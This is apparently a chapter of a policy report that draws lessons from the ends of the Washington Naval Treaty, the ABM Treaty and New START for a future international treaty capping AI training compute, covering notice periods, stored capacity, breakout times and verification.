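A compute treaty would have to last through years when its members quarreled about other things. Three arms control treaties between great powers have ended under this kind of strain. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended it.

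### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building more battleships while their economies struggled. In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop and scrap specific ships, which he named. The resulting treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons once they had replaced their old ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building a new capital ship for ten years. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930 and reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*,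 extended the pause through 1936.

Japanese strategists doubted that they could win a war with three fifths of American naval strength. In a history for the U.S. Naval Institute, Roger Dingman explains that Japan accepted this ratio in return for a freeze on bases and fortifications across much of the Pacific. An American fleet sent against Japan would arrive weakened, with no base nearby. The freeze may have done more for crisis stability than the tonnage limits, because it made attacking across the ocean harder.

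The limit on Japan's fleet relative to America's caused strain from the start. One admiral swore that war with America had begun when Japan accepted it, and his faction spent the next decade demanding 70 percent of American strength. In 1930, Japan got 69.75 percent in smaller warships but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The prime minister who pushed that compromise through, Osachi Hamaguchi, died after a gunman shot him. Japan then invaded Manchuria, left the League of Nations and demanded full equality at sea.

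The economic case for limits had also weakened. In the 1920s, political leaders thought cutting military spending would bring prosperity. By the mid-1930s, they had found that government spending, including spending on warships, could revive an economy.

Japan's rivals had at least two years' warning that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. On September 7, 1934, the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan would give notice of withdrawal by the end of the year, according to The World War II Multimedia Database. Japan gave formal notice on December 29. The treaty required two years' notice and could not end before December 31, 1936, so Japan left on the first possible date, and its notice ended the treaty for all five members.

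Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, told Washington that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, that none had agreed, and that Japan did not intend to enlarge its navy. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but accepted that any nation could decline to renew a treaty. British Official Wireless' *Naval Treaty* reported that The Times in London called the event grave although "universally foreseen".

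In 1934, while the naval treaty was still in force, Congress approved more than a hundred new ships to bring the U.S. fleet up to the treaty's limits. After Japan walked out of further talks in January 1936, the United States, Britain and France agreed to keep battleships to 35,000 tons. They raised that limit to 45,000 tons in 1938, after Japan refused to tell them what it was building. Japan was building two ships of about 64,000 tons each, which its designers had begun work on in 1934, before the treaty expired.

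The table shows what each of the three largest navies gave up and how much it later added. The 1936 figures use the tonnage the treaty assigned to each ship, and the figures for new battleships use planned tonnage.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept in 1922 (tons) | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Older ships to be scrapped | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Unfinished or planned ships given up | 13 | 4 | 14 |
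| Capital ships in 1936 (tons) | 456,200 | about 430,000 | 273,820 |
| New battleships finished, 1937–45 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Their tonnage | about 390,000 | about 175,000 | about 130,000 |
| Increase over 1936 | 85% | 41% | 47% |

The United States had by far the most unused capacity. O'Neil (2003), in *Interwar U.S. and Japanese National Product and Defense Expenditure*, puts American output in 1937 at $92.3 billion and Japan's, without its empire, at $8.8 billion. By these figures, the United States had ten times Japan's output but had agreed to less than twice its tonnage. O'Neil warns that the currency conversion is very rough, and a comparison based on local prices puts the output ratio at about five to one.

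According to O'Neil's figures, Japan's defense spending rose from about 6 percent of its output in 1936 to 18 percent in 1940, while U.S. defense spending rose from 1.3 percent to 2.3 percent. Japan was already straining to build up its military when the United States had barely begun.

The difference in shipbuilding capacity between Japan and the United States showed once they were at war. An American intelligence bulletin of June 1945, held by the Navy Department Library, estimates that Japan lost about 55 destroyers by the end of 1943 and announced only 23 new ones. The United States built 175 destroyers of a single class during the war. These figures don't show that the treaty caused the American surge, since the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan.

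America's unused capacity did not deter Japan from leaving the treaty, although Hamaguchi had warned that Japan could not win an arms race. That capacity may have encouraged Japan to attack when it did. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944, as new American ships arrived. The American oil embargo was a more immediate cause of the war, but a government that expected such a decline had a reason to fight early, as in Powell's model.

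### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses. Its negotiators reasoned that if one superpower could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles and might fear a first strike that left it too few to get through those defenses. From 1974, each country could have up to 100 interceptors at a single site. The Soviet Union put its site around Moscow, and the United States closed its own in 1976.

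By the late 1990s, many American officials worried less about Russia than about North Korea, which had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned a nationwide defense even against a handful of missiles, and in May 2001 President George W. Bush said that the United States had to move beyond it. A country leaving the treaty had to declare that extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests", but nobody else could overrule its judgment. Bush gave notice on December 13, and the treaty ended six months later, on June 13, 2002.

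President Putin called the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Such missiles encourage both sides to strike first in a crisis, because each one can destroy several enemy missiles and is itself a valuable target. But START II had never come into force, so Russia's declaration did not lift any limit then in effect. Three weeks earlier, Putin and President Bush had signed a separate treaty to cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, and both countries' totals kept falling for years.

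The longer-term effect of the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is in dispute. In March 2018, Putin presented several new weapons, including a maneuvering glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He said that Russia had developed them in response to the withdrawal. The designs partly support this claim, since all three could get around missile defenses.

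On the other side, the United States had only 44 long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Russia also needed to replace aging missiles and wanted to look powerful. The glide vehicle grew out of a Soviet project from the 1980s, before Bush gave notice, but Soviet engineers had started that project in response to President Reagan's plans for missile defense, so its age doesn't show that defenses were irrelevant.

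The withdrawal probably helped these projects win money and priority, but nobody can say how many of them Russia would have canceled if the treaty had survived. It did not start a race to build more weapons, and if it started a race to develop new kinds, the results took more than fifteen years to appear.

### New START

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged data every six months. The treaty weakened in stages:

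| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Both countries paused inspections because of the pandemic |
| August 2022 | Russia, six months into its full-scale war in Ukraine, refused to let inspections resume |
| February 2023 | Putin suspended Russia's participation but said Russia would respect the limits |
| March to June 2023 | The United States stopped sharing its data and most notifications, and revoked Russian inspectors' visas |
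| February 2026 | The treaty expired |

The United States said Russia's suspension had no legal basis because the treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but not suspension. It said its own measures were reversible if Russia returned to compliance. The two countries still exchanged some information, notifying each other of missile launches in advance under a 1988 agreement.

New START's limits survived for almost six years without inspections, including the three years after Russia suspended the treaty. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The United States reported 1,419 the following March. The State Department later judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the limit at times in 2024. American intelligence could watch silos, submarines and bomber bases from space well enough to rule out a large violation,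 but it could not count the warheads inside each missile.

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year after the treaty expired. President Trump wanted a "new, improved and modernized" deal that included China (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). When the treaty lapsed, there was reportedly a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Those six months ended with no dialogue under way, and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September 2026, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

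On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

China's position in these talks resembles Japan's in the 1930s. AP puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, so an agreement that froze all three arsenals would keep China a distant third. Trump said China asks whether the United States would give up 2,000 warheads in return for Chinese restraint, and that this would be hard for him.

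New START also left the United States and Russia with a lot of stored capacity. Their missiles can carry more warheads than they do now, and both countries keep spare warheads in storage. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that loading the spares could roughly double both deployed arsenals. Crews could arm more bombers within weeks, but reloading submarines would take months and silos a year or more. A Russian envoy told the state outlet Sputnik that Washington let the treaty lapse to use this capacity (Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026)). This is only one party's accusation, but it shows how stored capacity can create suspicion even when nobody has visibly used it.

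### Notice on paper and warning in practice

The three treaties required very different amounts of notice:

| | Washington | ABM | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required to leave | Two years | Six months | Three months |
| First public or reported sign | September 1934 | May 2001 | August 2022 |
| Limits ended | December 1936 | June 2002 | February 2026 |
| Time needed to exceed the limits significantly | Three to four years per battleship | About two years to the first new interceptors | Weeks to more than a year |

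Japan and the United States gave the notice that their treaties required. They lost little by doing so, because their rivals would have seen new battleships or interceptor sites long before construction finished. Russia stopped carrying out the parts of New START that it disliked, and the treaty's exit clause did not prevent this. So a notice period is most reliable when the country leaving would gain little from surprise.

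The Washington treaty handled sudden strain more thoroughly than New START did. A country that thought changed circumstances had affected its security could call a conference to amend the terms. The United States also had to convene one after eight years to consider new technology. In wartime, a party could suspend all its obligations except the bans on turning scrapped ships back into warships and on seizing ships that its yards were building for other countries.

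A promise not to reuse scrapped ships was easy to keep because little remained of them. But the 1930 treaty only required Japan to partly disarm the battlecruiser Hiei, which it then used for training. Japan began rebuilding the ship for combat in late 1936 and finished about three years later.

### Two readings of the record

Skeptics can argue that arms control fails when governments need it most. The naval limits held through the calm 1920s and ended as Japan prepared to expand. New START's inspections stopped during the most dangerous period in relations between Washington and Moscow in decades. On this view, a treaty is mostly a result of good relations between governments, and it ends when those relations break down.

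Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a history of the US Navy in the Second World War, thought the naval treaties had left Guam and the Philippines defenseless and that the Navy would have been better prepared without the treaties. Yet Congress might never have paid for the ships and bases they prevented. In 1921, Senator William Borah was already trying to stop battleship construction by cutting the Navy's funds.

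On a more favorable reading, treaties make limits and information last longer than they would under rivalry alone. The pause in battleship building lasted about fifteen years, through several changes of government. Russia said it would respect New START's limits even while at war with a country the United States was arming. Many Japanese later concluded that their country had prospered under the naval limits and might have avoided war if weak politicians had stood up to the admirals.

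The cases alone don't support either reading, because governments choose which treaties to sign. On the day New START took effect, Russia was already below both limits, with 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers. Its compliance over the next decade is therefore weak evidence about whether a treaty can hold a country back from something it badly wants.

An invented example shows how misleading this selection can be. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals and treaties have no effect. Of the 40 calm pairs, 80 percent sign a treaty and 90 percent avoid an arms race. Of the 60 tense pairs, 10 percent sign and 30 percent avoid a race. About 81 percent of the pairs that signed will still avoid a race, compared with 38 percent of those that didn't, so treaties will seem to more than double the chance of avoiding one.

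The bias can also make treaties look less effective than they are. Governments may negotiate because an arms race is already under way, as they did in 1921, so the rivals who sign may be more dangerous than average.

Comparing weapons under the same treaty avoids part of the problem. The Washington treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships, but it limited only the size and guns of individual cruisers, not their number. The same governments, facing the same rivals, stopped building battleships but kept building cruisers, and the 1927 Geneva talks failed because of their dispute over cruisers. This suggests that the limits on battleships had an effect but also pushed some of the competition into cruisers. Battleships may have been easier to give up, though, because the First World War had raised doubts about their value.

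In the Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted 60 percent of American capital-ship tonnage although its navy wanted 70, and the United States gave up 13 capital ships it had begun to build. Both navies would have chosen to concede less. The record therefore suggests that treaties can hold governments to limits their armed forces dislike, at least for some years, but none of these three treaties stopped a government that had decided to leave.

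### What carries over to compute

Of the problems that strained the interwar naval treaties, resentment of a lower rank is probably the most likely to recur under compute caps. Japan left the treaties over its ratio, even though ending the limits helped the much richer United States more. China could likewise come to resent a compute ratio that served its security fairly well when it signed. The naval treaties also limited battleships, which led navies to compete in building cruisers. Companies that could not train larger models would similarly put more effort into better algorithms and inference.

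The long warning times do not carry over if a cap leaves large numbers of chips ready to use. In the earlier breakout example, a million chips could finish a dangerous training run in 29 days, less than a tenth of the time it took to build a battleship. An exit clause could restore some of the warning, but only if the departing government obeyed it. If it gave three months' notice and kept its chips off forbidden work during that period, its rival would have about 119 days before the run finished. The rival would not need to detect or attribute anything, but it would still need 60 days to decide and respond with the middling delays used earlier, or 150 with the slow ones. Slow governments would therefore need a notice period of at least four months. If the departing government instead suspended the agreement overnight, as Russia did, its rival would have only the 29 days.

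New START's survival without inspections is also a poor guide to how a compute cap would fare. Each side could still monitor the other's missiles by satellite, but satellite images could not show how many chips were inside a data center or what the chips were doing.

Small violations also mattered less under New START. If Russia had secretly added 100 warheads, its total would have risen by about 6 percent and the United States could still have retaliated. Daley therefore treats arms control as a source of methods for verifying AI agreements, not as evidence that states will want them. Some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting rough equality and mutual vulnerability. If a small lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, rivals would have no comparable reason to tolerate small violations.

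Stored capacity would also be faster to use in AI than it was in shipbuilding. The United States took years to turn its economic strength into a fleet, so Japan had time to attack first. A country that could restart AI training within days would give its rival much less time to act, provided that its chips and researchers survived the first attack. But the same speed would leave diplomats very little time to find out why an inspector had been sent home.

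Like the Washington treaty, a compute treaty could keep some duties in force when a government suspends the rest. For example, the sealed meters mentioned earlier might keep reporting after the inspectors left. Russia kept announcing its missile launches after it suspended New START, partly because that duty came from a separate agreement. Negotiators could put the meters in a separate agreement too, so that a government angry about the cap would have to decide separately to switch them off.
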